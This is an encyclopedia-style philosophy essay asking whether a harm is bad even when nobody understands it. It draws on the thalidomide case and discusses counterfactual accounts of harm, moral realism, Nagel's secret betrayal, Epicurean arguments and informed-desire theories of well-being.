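# Whether a harm is bad even if no one understands it

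## What it means for a harm to be unexplained

A harm is an event or state that makes things go worse for someone. It is unexplained when people lack part of the explanation, whether that is its cause, the reason it is bad, its name, or its purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether the badness of such a harm depends on anyone being able to understand it. The question belongs partly to metaethics, which studies what moral and evaluative claims are about and what makes them true, and partly to the theory of well-being, which studies what makes a life go better or worse for the person living it. The question also matters in practice, because doctors, regulators and courts regularly deal with injuries that nobody can yet explain.

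Thalidomide is a well-documented case. On 2 October 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling it over the counter as a remedy for insomnia, under the name Contergan. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts that the company declared the drug completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness, because rodents tolerated such high doses. It reached 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Reports of babies with severe malformations followed. The most striking was phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are short or missing and the hand or foot sits close to the trunk. At first people missed or denied the connection. In 1961 two clinicians working independently, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, confirmed that the drug was the cause, and Contergan was withdrawn from sale that year.

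Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape put the number of victims at nearly 10,000, of whom about 5,000 survived childhood. Vargesson puts it at more than 10,000 and adds that the true number will probably never be known, because many affected pregnancies likely ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

For almost fifty years after 1961, biologists knew that thalidomide deformed babies' limbs but not how it did so. In 2010 researchers identified the main protein it binds to, cereblon, which is part of the cellular machinery that tags other proteins for destruction. They still didn't know which protein's destruction deformed the limbs. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide and two of its close chemical relatives, then measured roughly 10,000 proteins. Only SALL4, which helps direct limb growth, fell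 significantly under all three drugs. People with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have missing thumbs and malformed arms so similar to those of thalidomide survivors that doctors have mistaken one condition for the other. Thalidomide doesn't degrade SALL4 in rodents, which would explain why the drug had seemed harmless in them.

The explanation still has gaps. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape pointed out in 2018 that nobody had yet reproduced the limb defects in a mouse carrying the human forms of both proteins, and that thalidomide destroys other proteins that might contribute. Further research, reviewed in *Comprehensive Search for Genes Involved in Thalidomide Teratogenicity* (2025), implicates one of these, p63. The left arm was usually more severely affected than the right "for reasons unknown", according to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* (2023).

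### Four things that may be missing

"Nobody could explain it" can mean several things, and thalidomide helps to pull them apart.

A harm is most obviously unexplained when people don't know its cause or its mechanism (the chain of causes that produces it). People can know one without the other. Until 1961 doctors knew neither the cause nor the mechanism of the malformations produced by thalidomide. After 1961 they knew the cause and could act on it. The wave of malformations stopped once countries withdrew the drug, more than half a century before anyone showed that thalidomide destroys the protein SALL4. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, the physician at the Food and Drug Administration who handled the application, had kept thalidomide off the market with even less knowledge, relying chiefly on reports of nerve damage in adults who took it and a worry about pregnancy.

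A harm can also be unexplained because we don't know why the outcome is bad. This was not a great puzzle with thalidomide, since anyone could see, without any discovery about proteins, why it was bad for a child to die in infancy of a malformed heart or to go through life in pain. It is harder to explain why a painless death is bad. Hardly anyone doubts that a painless death at twenty is normally bad for the person who dies, but if death simply ends her existence, it doesn't put her in a bad state. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, holds that death is bad because of the good life it prevents. People grieved over early deaths long before philosophers had this kind of explanation, which some philosophers still dispute.

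Sometimes people lack a concept for the harm. In September 1961 the German scientist Wiedemann described the malformations later traced to thalidomide as a single clinical syndrome. According to the review article *Teratology*, this was the first publication to alert the scientific world to them. Before that, a doctor might have seen one affected baby, or three, without a category that linked the cases. Social harms can go unnamed for longer. Women put up with unwanted advances at work for generations before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s.

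Finally, a harm may be unexplained in the sense that it serves no purpose. A parent who asks why this happened to her child may know all about cereblon and still feel that her question is unanswered, because she wants to know what the suffering was for. When the mechanism of a harm is unknown, there is normally one to find, but a harm may have no purpose at all. An argument about harms whose explanation is unknown therefore does not carry over to harms that have no explanation.

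### Harm, badness and wrongness

Harm here means an event or state that makes things go worse for someone. Badness is the property of an outcome that counts against it, whether or not anyone did wrong. Wrongness belongs to actions and usually depends on what the agent knew or should have known. Vargesson reports that people still dispute what tests Grünenthal carried out, when it became aware of the danger, and whether anyone could have stopped the thalidomide disaster sooner. Nobody successfully prosecuted the company or any individual over it. All of this bears on how wrongly the company acted, but not on whether the children were worse off. A flood can harm people without anyone having done wrong, which is why Pitcovski requires any account of harm to distinguish harming from blameworthiness.

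Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, also distinguishes harm from harming. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, we can ask what makes Bob's condition a harm, and separately what makes Ann the person who harmed him. The badness of unexplained harms mostly concerns the first question.

Badness can also be intrinsic or instrumental. Intrinsic value is the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake", phrases collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, and intrinsic badness is its negative counterpart. Instrumental badness is badness through effects. Severe pain is bad in itself on almost every view. Swallowing a tablet is bad, if at all, only instrumentally. It is more controversial whether a missing arm is bad in itself or only through its effects on the person. The two kinds of badness call for different explanations. To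 explain why the tablet was bad, a biologist traces its effects from the drug to cereblon to SALL4 to the limb, and on to whatever the child suffers or misses. That chain ends in something bad in itself, and more biochemistry will not explain why *that* is bad. If anything does explain it, the explanation lies in the grounds of badness, the facts that make a bad thing bad.

### The counterfactual comparative account

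The most widely held theory of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, state it, an event is harmful for someone overall to the extent that she is worse off than she would have been had it not occurred. If W stands for the total well-being in a person's life, then

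harm of an event = W without the event − W with the event,

and a negative result means that the event benefited her.

Suppose that a girl whose mother took thalidomide has a life containing 40 units of well-being, and that without the drug it would have contained 70. The numbers are invented, but on them the drug harmed her by 70 − 40 = 30 units. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the harm, so the result is the same in 1959, when nobody knew the cause, as in 2018, when Donovan's team found that the drug destroys the protein SALL4.

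Understanding can still affect the amounts being summed. Say that the girl spends years tormented by not knowing why her arms are short, and that this lowers her total well-being by another 5 units, to 35. Her ignorance has then harmed her in the way that a headache might. The counterfactual account needs no adjustment to cover this, because on that account the torment is one more loss of well-being.

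Understanding could also enter the account less obviously, through W. The account can be combined with any theory of well-being, and Pitcovski and Peet think its defenders can stay neutral between such theories. If well-being were simply pleasure minus pain, W would involve experience but no understanding. But some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. On their view, W already refers to an understanding she would have under ideal conditions, even if nobody ever has it. So the fact that the formula doesn't mention understanding does not settle much about whether harm depends on it, because that also depends on which theory of well-being defines W.

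The account has many critics. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a villain who sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. If gas in one eye makes Batman 10 units worse off and gas in both makes him 20 units worse off, the formula gives a harm of −10, which makes the attack a benefit. Pitcovski and Peet raise the worry that, if the laws of nature are chancy, a few of the ways things might have gone without an event are nearly always freakishly good or bad, so the harm of any event is indeterminate across a huge range. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that in most standard cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off.

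In another of Johansson and Risberg's cases, Robin is in intense pain, and an essentially omniscient being immediately believes that he is. If the being had not formed that belief, it would have been because Robin felt no pain. The formula therefore counts the belief as harmful to Robin. This is absurd, since only the pain and whatever led to it made his life worse. The case shows that knowledge of a harm can always accompany it without contributing to it.

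None of these critics proposes to fix the theory by adding a condition about understanding. Johansson and Risberg would define harming someone as adversely affecting her well-being. Unruh holds that a person suffers harm if she is in a state of ill-being or has less well-being than before. Pitcovski's alternative is the most relevant here, because it defines an event's harm by the good and bad states that obtain, or fail to obtain, *because* the event occurs. He leaves open which theory of explanation is correct, but on the most natural reading, "because" refers to a relation between facts that can hold before anyone has discovered it. The children born in 1959, for example, had short limbs because of the drug even before anyone had made the connection.

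### Experiencing, knowing and understanding

A person can experience a harm, know that it has happened, or understand it, without doing all three. A newborn in pain experiences a harm but has no thoughts about what is wrong. Unruh gives the example of a professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She is still very intelligent, yet it seems right that she has suffered a harm. If we add that she feels nothing and never notices the change, she neither experiences the harm nor knows about it. A strict hedonist would deny that she had lost anything, unless the change later deprived her of some pleasure. Anyone who agrees with Unruh that she was harmed has to accept that people can be harmed without feeling it.

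Understanding a harm means grasping why it happens, so a person can know that something is harmful without understanding it. Lenz and McBride knew in 1961 that thalidomide damaged embryos, but they did not understand how.

Whether a harm is unexplained also depends on whose understanding is meant. Doctors in Brazil prescribe thalidomide for complications of leprosy. Vargesson reports that some patients have shared it with people who did not know of the danger, and more children have been born with the damage it causes. Specialists had known the cause for decades, but the families had not. The children suffered the same kind of harm as in 1959.

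### How badness might depend on understanding

The claim that badness depends on understanding has stronger and weaker versions. In all of them, understanding a harm means knowing why the outcome is bad, rather than how it came about.

| Strength of the claim | An outcome is bad only if | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual understanding | someone, at some time, understands why it is bad | A bad outcome whose badness nobody ever understands |
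| Possible understanding | some thinker of a kind that really exists could understand why | A bad outcome whose badness is beyond all such thinkers |
| Ideal understanding | a thinker with full information and faultless reasoning could understand why | A bad outcome whose badness would escape even that thinker |
| Existing explanation | there is an explanation of why it is bad, whether or not any thinker could grasp it | An outcome that is bad for no further reason |

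Each claim implies the one below it. If someone does understand, someone can. If a real thinker can, so can an ideal one, provided the ideal thinker knows what suffering is like. And even an ideal thinker cannot grasp an explanation that does not exist. Refuting a claim therefore also refutes every claim above it. A single outcome that was bad for no reason would refute them all, while a bad outcome that no human being ever understood would refute only the top one.

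The thalidomide case refutes the idea that a harm is not bad until someone can say how it came about, since the children were badly off while nobody understood the mechanism. It does not refute the claim that a harm is bad only if someone understands why it is bad, because people in 1959 already understood why it is bad for a baby to suffer and die.

A better test is the pain of an animal that lived long before humans existed. The animal felt the pain, but feeling pain is not the same as understanding it, and presumably nothing alive at the time could have said why pain is bad. A defender of the top claim can reply that people understand it now. That reply is consistent with the wording of the claim, but it strangely implies that whether the animal's pain was bad depends on whether a thinking species happened to evolve millions of years later.

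The claim is also circular if it means that understanding *makes* an outcome bad. A person can understand why an outcome is bad only if it is already bad, so its badness can't depend on her understanding.

For these reasons the dispute is mostly over the three weaker claims. Philosophers who deny that any moral truth could lie beyond all possible recognition are defending the second or the third, depending on whose recognition they mean. Those who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed hold something close to the third, though the claim in the table is about understanding rather than wanting. The fourth does not depend on any mind, so it can be accepted without the other three by someone who thinks that badness is stance-independent, meaning that it holds regardless of what anyone, actual or ideal, believes or feels. Only a philosopher who thinks that some things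 are bad without any ground has to reject all four.

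## The view that badness needs no one's understanding

Many philosophers think that a harm can be fully bad for its victim even if nobody, including the victim, understands why it is bad. They think understanding helps people notice, prevent and treat harms but plays no part in making them bad. The best-known defenders of this view are moral realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines realists as those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. This definition allows a realist to think that moral facts are facts about what people approve of. Many realists add the further claim that moral facts don't depend on what people think, and this claim makes badness independent of understanding.

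### Stance-independence

Russ Shafer-Landau calls the further claim stance-independence. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, describes it as the thesis that no privileged stance makes moral facts true by ratifying them. A stance is an attitude such as believing, approving or condemning. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, includes attitudes that nobody actually has. Roughly, a fact is stance-independent if we can fully describe what it consists in without mentioning any attitude that anyone has or would have. The badness of cruelty would fail this condition if cruelty were bad because most people condemn it, or because a perfectly informed judge would condemn it.

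Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, calls a subject matter objective if its truths hold independently of what we "think or feel about them". Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not be if everyone wore and admired them. Smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch holds that moral truths are like the truth about smoking, so everyone could be wrong about them at once.

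Badness can be stance-independent and still depend on minds. Without a mind there would be no pain, and pain is the clearest example of something bad. But the fact that pain is bad is supposed to hold whatever anyone thinks of it. A lamb with a broken leg feels pain and has no opinion or feeling about that fact. Schechter makes room for such cases by claiming independence only for the fundamental moral facts. It might be a fundamental fact that severe pain is bad. That fact, together with a fact about the lamb's mind, implies that the lamb is badly off.

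### Animals and infants

The simplest argument for independence starts from creatures that suffer without understanding anything about it.

1. Severe pain is bad for a lamb or a newborn baby that feels it.
2. The lamb or baby does not understand why its pain is bad.
3. Whether anyone else understands why makes no difference to how bad the pain is for the lamb or baby.
4. Therefore the badness of the pain does not depend on anyone's actually understanding it.

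The second premise is only that the lamb doesn't understand why its pain is bad. Someone might object that the lamb is perfectly aware of how bad its pain is. Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, holds something like this, since he thinks that perceiving the badness of pain doesn't even require a conception of oneself. But the premise is compatible with this view, because perceiving that a pain is bad takes less than understanding why it is bad.

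The third premise extends the argument from the sufferer to everyone else. To test it, suppose two lambs break a leg in the same way. One is alone on a hillside and the other is in front of a vet who has thought hard about why pain is bad. The vet's understanding matters a great deal if it leads her to give a painkiller. Until she does, the lamb in front of her is no worse off than the lamb on the hill.

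### Badness as a way of feeling

Hedonists can explain why the lamb needs no understanding to be badly off. They hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for anyone and pain the only thing bad in itself, so any creature that can feel pain can be badly off. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, develops this into a theory of what badness is. She argues that all unpleasant experiences share a felt quality, that this quality is intrinsic badness, and that we get our concept of badness from feeling it. On her theory, an unpleasant experience is bad no matter how anyone judges it, including the person having it.

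The theory could also explain how we know that anything is bad. Schechter thinks the most pressing epistemic objection to strong moral realism is that it is hard to explain why our moral beliefs should be reliable if moral facts are independent of us and cause nothing in the natural world. On Hewitt's theory, we know that pain is bad because we are directly acquainted with its badness.

An old argument of G. E. Moore's threatens any view that identifies badness with a felt quality. If the two were identical, asking whether an experience with that quality is bad should be as senseless as asking whether a triangle has three sides. Yet the question seems open, just as a person who understands the word "pleasant" can still wonder whether what is pleasant is good. Hewitt replies that it seems open because we also call things good or bad all things considered, which depends on their effects, and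 because we mistake the value of what we associate with an experience for the value of the experience itself. Many realists instead answer Moore by pointing out that a competent speaker can wonder whether water is H2O even though it is. Hewitt can't rely on that answer, because she claims that the link between the felt quality and badness is conceptual, whereas people learned the composition of water through experiment.

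The shared quality is also hard to find. The pain of a frozen foot feels very different from the pain of a sunburned back. In *Bad by Nature*, Massin quotes Austen Clark, who could find nothing common to his pains except what the words "bad" or "aversive" express. Massin concludes that badness is part of what it is to be a pain. Unlike Hewitt, he holds that pains are episodes in the body rather than experiences, and he adds that something can be bad for a person, as a poison is, without her knowing or experiencing that it is bad for her. Clark thinks pains have in common that the sufferer is disposed to avoid them. If that disposition is also what makes pain bad, the badness of pain rests on an attitude and may not be stance-independent in Cuneo's sense. The badness would still require no understanding, because a lamb can be disposed to avoid a pain that it knows nothing about.

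### The secret betrayal

Some philosophers think a harm doesn't have to be felt to be bad either. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considers a man whose friends betray him but who never suffers as a result. Anyone who believes that what you don't know can't hurt you has to say that this is no misfortune for him, and that betrayal is bad only because its victims suffer when they find out.

Nagel thinks that this gets the explanation the wrong way round. In the text that the journal *Noûs* printed in 1970 he remarked, in a parenthesis, that if betrayal is bad in its own right we can explain why discovering it causes suffering. A later revision by Nagel makes this a central point. The natural view, he writes there, is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and he rejects the reverse explanation. We can set out the argument like this:

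1. A woman who discovers that her friends betrayed her is reasonably unhappy about it.
2. Her unhappiness is reasonable only if the betrayal was bad for her apart from that unhappiness.
3. So the betrayal was already bad for her before she discovered it.
4. If it was already bad for her, it would have been bad for her even if she had never discovered it.
5. Therefore a betrayal can be bad for someone who never knows of it.

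The second premise is open to doubt. A hedonist might say that the woman's unhappiness is reasonable because friends who have betrayed her once may do it again and cause her pain. But if she finds out after all the friends have died, she has nothing more to fear from them, and her unhappiness still seems reasonable. The hedonist does better to say that she is unhappy because her friends wronged her, which they could do without harming her. We can reasonably be upset to hear of a stranger's betrayal, although it did us no harm. To answer this, Nagel must add that the woman is reasonably sorry for herself as well as indignant. Most people would probably grant that, but someone already convinced that every harm has to be felt would not.

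Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the *victim* need not know of the harm. Her friends know what they did and may understand why it is bad for her. To make it a harm that nobody understands, we have to add that the friends thought their lies were harmless gossip and soon forgot them. It is hard to see how their thoughtlessness could have made the betrayal less bad for her.

Nagel and the hedonists agree that badness needs no understanding, but they disagree about this case because hedonists deny that a betrayal harms someone if it never affects how she feels. Suppose that the woman's life contains 70 units of felt well-being with or without the betrayal. Hedonists count only felt well-being, so they use the counterfactual formula to calculate a harm of 70 − 70 = 0. A philosopher who thinks that having loyal friends is worth, say, 5 units in itself gets 75 − 70 = 5.

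Most theorists reject hedonism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death*, and examples of this kind are a large part of the reason. It would be a grave misfortune if your spouse came to despise you but feigned love so well that you lost no pleasure. Robert Nozick imagined an Experience Machine that would give its user extremely pleasant experiences for the rest of her life, and claimed that we would refuse to plug in. Hewitt replies that, in the situations we actually face, hedonism conflicts with our moral intuitions much less than people suppose. Real betrayals, for instance, tend to come out, or to cool a friendship in ways the victim notices. But this defends hedonism better as a practical guide than as an account of Nagel's case, in which the victim never finds out.

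### The experience requirement

The hedonist's verdict on secret betrayal follows from a more general principle, the experience requirement, which says that nothing is bad for a person unless it enters her experience. The principle goes back to Epicurus, who told Menoeceus that "all good and evil lie in sensation". Cyr reconstructs his argument about death in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*. Everything that is bad for a person consists in sensation, and a dead person has no sensations, so death cannot be bad for the one who dies. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that death ends a person's existence but can still be bad for her has to reject the claim about sensation.

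Cyr offers the secret betrayal as a counterexample to the Epicurean claim that a harm must be experienced. An Epicurean can reply that the betrayal does no harm, but must then say the same of many privacy violations that the victim never notices. A more cautious Epicurean might require only that the victim *could* have experienced the harm. The betrayed woman meets that requirement because she might have found out, whereas a dead person can't find out anything.

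John Martin Fischer designed a case to block this reply. The false friends arrange for a man named White to stop news of the betrayal from ever reaching the victim. White would succeed whatever anyone tried, so she cannot find out, but the betrayal still seems bad for her. The example works against an Epicurean who thinks that harm requires a real chance of discovery. It works less well against someone who thinks that harm requires only the capacity to mind, because White does not affect the victim's ability to mind the betrayal.

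Martha Nussbaum has formulated a version of the Epicurean argument that relies on this capacity. It holds that an event can be bad for someone only if she exists at the time as a subject of at least possible experience. The betrayed woman meets this condition, but the dead person doesn't. Nagel describes a case between these two, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. He doesn't mind his condition and cannot understand what he has lost. His mental state is much as it was at three months old, when nobody pitied him. Yet most people would call the injury a severe misfortune for him. Nagel argues that good and ill fortune belong to a person with a history and possibilities, and that we miss the misfortune if we look only at his present state.

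Nussbaum objected that this example gets part of its force from the damaged man's continued existence, whereas a dead person no longer exists. She later made some concessions, and thinks it plausible that burning the *Aeneid* when Virgil died, as he is said to have asked, would have changed the significance of his life of striving. A convinced Epicurean will reply that it could have made no difference to Virgil. Cyr concludes that neither side seems able to convince the other with examples, which Fischer calls a "dialectical stalemate".

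The stalemate matters less to whether harm requires understanding than to whether death is bad. The Epicurean may be right about betrayal, privacy and death, but she still thinks a toothache is bad for a baby who understands nothing about it. The experience requirement rules out some harms, but it doesn't make the remaining ones depend on anyone's understanding.

### Harms that whole societies have missed

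The argument from moral error starts from history.

1. Slavery was very bad for enslaved people, even in societies that generally accepted it.
2. If the badness of a harm depended on general recognition in the society where it happens, slavery would not have been bad for enslaved people in those societies.
3. Therefore the badness of a harm does not depend on such recognition.

Enoch supports a similar conclusion with a joke he borrows from Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the child's dislike is the only thing that counts against his eating spinach, and he wouldn't dislike it in the situation he imagines. But nobody laughs when a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. What he says makes sense, and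 Enoch infers that we don't treat the wrongness of slavery as depending on our attitudes.

Enoch's examples concern wrongness and don't apply directly to harm. People who accepted slavery could have been mistaken about what they were entitled to do while knowing how miserable it made others. The enslaved people also belonged to those societies, and they knew that slavery was bad for them. Surgery on newborns is a clearer example of people failing to see the harm itself. Well into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that newborns felt little pain. But those doctors still knew why pain is bad, and were wrong only about whether the babies felt it.

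The argument therefore needs victims who share the mistake. One example is a girl who grows up where everyone, including her, believes that girls have no use for reading. She never feels that she has missed anything. If she has still missed a great deal, she has suffered a harm that neither she nor anyone around her understands. A hedonist can accept the example only if reading would have given her more pleasure or spared her some pain.

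Enoch claims only that the slavery case shows moral thought *aspires* to objectivity, which leaves open whether there are any objective moral truths. Many religious people would likewise treat their doctrines as true whatever anyone believed, and this doesn't make the doctrines true. An error theorist, who thinks that no moral claim is true, can still find the spinach joke funny but not the slavery version. It is also uncertain whether most people share Enoch's reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that many studies meant to measure whether ordinary people regard morality as objective seem instead to have measured whether they think it is the same for everyone.

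Schechter takes a subtler difficulty from David Lewis. If "bad" just means "condemned by the standards that we in fact have now", then eighteenth-century slavery was bad, because our present standards condemn it, and it would still have been bad if we had grown up with different standards. Someone who thinks that badness depends on attitudes can therefore agree with everything Enoch says about slavery. But she can't easily allow that our present standards might be badly wrong. Anyone who suspects that we are now blind to some great harm, as earlier societies were, has a reason to reject her view.

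### Expressivists can say it too

Expressivists deny that moral claims are, at bottom, reports of facts. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Blackburn (2002) describes moralising as a practical activity in which people express attitudes and put pressure on plans, intentions and conduct. People talk as if there were a moral reality, and Blackburn sees nothing wrong with this. He says philosophers who demand some fact behind the talk are mistaken. He calls his position quasi-realism.

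Blackburn denies that such a view makes cruelty bad only because we are against it. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) breaks his reasoning into steps. Blackburn treats the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". He then uses his accounts of "if" and "not" to work out what attitudes a person expresses by asserting or denying the second sentence. To assert it is, roughly, to be willing to tolerate kicking dogs wherever people have stopped minding it. Blackburn finds that attitude repugnant, so he denies the sentence. When he imagines a world in which everyone enjoys kicking dogs, he judges it with the attitudes he has in this one, and he condemns the kicking.

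In *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, Sinclair explains that a person's attitudes determine which moral judgments she makes. If she disapproves of torture because of the unnecessary pain it causes, then in her view the pain makes torture wrong. She would judge differently if her attitudes changed, but it doesn't follow that torture would then be all right. An expressivist can likewise say that a dog's pain would be bad for the dog even if nobody thought so.

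Critics usually object that Blackburn has answered a moral question but avoided a philosophical one. They say an expressivist who looks at morality from outside has to admit that wrongness depends on our attitudes. Blackburn replies that there is no such outside question: "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing." Sun (2022) sides with the critics in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*.

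Berker finds the fault earlier, in the step that replaces "because" with "if". Suppose that acts are required just when they maximise happiness, and that a certain act does so. Then if the act weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But the act is required *because* it maximises happiness, not the other way round. So "because" means more than the conditional does, and expressivists need an account of it. Berker offers one that draws on the difference between what makes a fact obtain and what a person bases an attitude on, then raises a problem for his own proposal.

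His objection does not affect all of Blackburn's position. Blackburn can still assert the conditional "Cruelty would be bad even if no one thought so", whether or not he has a good account of "because". It is harder for him to explain what he means when he adds that the victim's pain, rather than anyone's disapproval, is what *makes* cruelty bad. Still, claiming that a harm's badness doesn't depend on anyone recognising it does not by itself commit a person to realism.

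### Actual and possible understanding

All three arguments rely on harms that somebody is able to understand. We understand why the lamb's pain is bad. The betrayed woman would understand what her friends did to her if the news got past White, and people today understand what slavery did to its victims. This is almost unavoidable, because a philosopher who gives an example of a bad outcome must already recognise that it is bad, and will usually have some idea why. The arguments therefore count against the claim that an outcome is bad only if someone actually understands why, but not against the claim that it is bad only if someone *could* understand why.

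Adding or removing understanding made no difference to how badly off the lambs were, but only actual understanding varied between them. The pain of the lamb on the hillside could have been understood just as well as the pain of the lamb in front of the vet, so the comparison can't show that badness is also independent of possible understanding. Shafer-Landau's and Cuneo's definitions exclude dependence on hypothetical attitudes as well as actual ones, so full stance-independence is a stronger claim than these arguments support. A philosopher can accept all three arguments and still hold that what is bad for a person must be something she would mind if she were fully informed, or agree with Crispin Wright that no moral truth lies beyond all possible recognition.

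## The view that what is bad for someone must be something she could mind

Some philosophers hold that nothing is bad in itself for a person unless she minds it, or would mind it if she knew more. They accept that a harm can escape everyone's notice, including the victim's. But they think that what is bad for a person must have some connection to her, and that something she would not mind however much she learned lacks that connection.

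Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Facts and Values* (1986). He wrote that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have a connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least "if he were rational and aware". A view without this requirement would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call the requirement the resonance constraint, or the alienation constraint. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates it with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only makes her feel ashamed. It would be strange to insist that these things are good in themselves for her.

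### From what is good to what is bad

Railton was writing about goods. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, builds a constraint on goods in stages, and reversing each stage gives a constraint on harms. On the simplest version, a state is bad in itself for someone at a given time only if she minds it then. This is too strict, because a woman estranged from her daughter can mind it for years without thinking about it every minute. A standing attitude therefore has to count as well as a passing feeling. Someone might also be unaware of the state, in which case we should ask whether she would mind it if she became aware of it. A secret betrayal easily passes this test, because the victim would be horrified to hear of it.

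Awareness may not be enough either. A wife can know exactly how her husband speaks to her but mistake his contempt for affection. She would mind if she recognized the contempt. On the final version of the view, therefore, a state is bad in itself for a person only if she minds it, or would mind it if she were better informed and reasoned without mistakes.

Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, calls the general idea behind this view the dissonance constraint. It says that there must be a negative connection between a person and anything that is bad in itself for her. Kelley adds that if she is capable of negative attitudes, such as aversion, those attitudes make the connection. He imagines a man, Stewart, who stubs his toe on the bed frame every morning. At first Stewart hates the sensation, but eventually gets so used to it that it bothers him no more than brushing his teeth. Kelley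 finds it overwhelmingly plausible that the sensation is no longer bad in itself for Stewart, and that this is partly because he has stopped minding it.

Kelley also adapts an argument for the constraint from Dale Dorsey's work on goods. A state that is bad *for you* must not only be bad but also stand in some special relation to you, and for creatures like us a negative attitude supplies that relation. The last step is weak, because a headache already stands in a special relation to the person who has it, whatever her attitude to it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments by Connie Rosati for the related claim that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good in itself for her, and concludes that none succeeds. Hawkins admits that philosophers have opposing intuitions about the constraint and that the disagreement seems impossible to resolve.

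### Asking a better-informed self

To apply the constraint we need to know how much better informed the person should be. The usual answer is fully informed. Railton thought that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want if he knew everything relevant and made no mistakes. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, calls this an "ideal advisor" account, because it is as if a perfected version of the person were advising him. The procedure has three steps:

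1. Take the actual person, with her own tastes and temperament.
2. Give her complete and vivid knowledge of her circumstances and of what each life open to her would be like, and correct any errors in her reasoning.
3. Ask what this informed self would want her actual self to want for its own sake, supposing that she were about to take her actual self's place.

The third step concerns the actual self because she and her fully informed self have different needs. A fully informed woman doesn't need a map, but she would want her actual self, who is lost, to have one.

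The girl who thinks, like everyone around her, that girls have no use for reading might love stories and walk for miles to hear one, yet not mind being unable to read. We imagine keeping her love of stories and adding the knowledge she lacks, such as what it is like to be absorbed in a novel for a week, and the drawbacks of reading, including what the neighbours would say. Then we ask the informed girl what she wants for her actual self, who can't read. If she wants her actual self to have that absorption for its own sake, then it would be good for the actual girl, and she is worse off without it even though nobody in the village knows this. If she wants her actual self to read only so that she can earn more, then reading would be good for her only instrumentally.

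Her sister, who is bored by every story and happiest with the goats, might learn the same facts and not care. On Railton's view, the sister would then have missed nothing that is good in itself for her. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for everyone would say both girls had missed something.

An ideal-advisor theory is stronger than the constraint. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjectivists think the right sort of desire makes a thing good for a person, rather than merely indicating that it is. The theory is therefore an account of what makes a harm bad. The constraint is only a necessary condition, so a philosopher can accept it and think that something else makes a harm bad.

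### What the view does not say

Minding something doesn't require understanding it. A woman with a pain that no doctor can explain still minds it, even if she has never wondered why pain is bad. Her fully informed self would know the cause, but this view requires only that she would still mind the pain. So the view differs from the claim that an outcome is bad only if an ideal thinker could understand why. The two are most alike in the ideal-advisor theory. If a state is bad for someone *because* her informed self would mind it, then an informed self who knew this would also know why the state was bad.

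The view also covers only intrinsic badness. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) points out that a thirsty man would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison and not water. The example shows how information can improve our desires, but poison is bad only instrumentally, so it would be just as dangerous if nobody could ever recognise it or object to swallowing it. In the thalidomide case, the view applies only to the pain and whatever else was bad in itself for the child.

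### Why information should matter

Enoch objects in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to ask how a person would react if she were better informed. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were simply whatever the watch read, there would be no point in improving the watch. Similarly, it makes sense to consult a better-informed person if her reactions track a badness that is there anyway, but not if they create it. Enoch thinks subjectivists must therefore either rely on actual desires, and get too many cases wrong, or rely on informed desires, and abandon the idea that made their view attractive.

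Sobel replies that the information does track something independent, namely what the options are like. Testers who want to find out which ice cream a woman likes best might clean her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them, so that she reacts to the actual taste of each flavour and not to lingering toothpaste. They don't need to know the answer in advance, or to think that one flavour is best for her apart from her liking it. Similarly, a desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. The wife who takes contempt for affection has no objection to what she thinks is happening, but we learn little from this about her attitude to what is actually happening.

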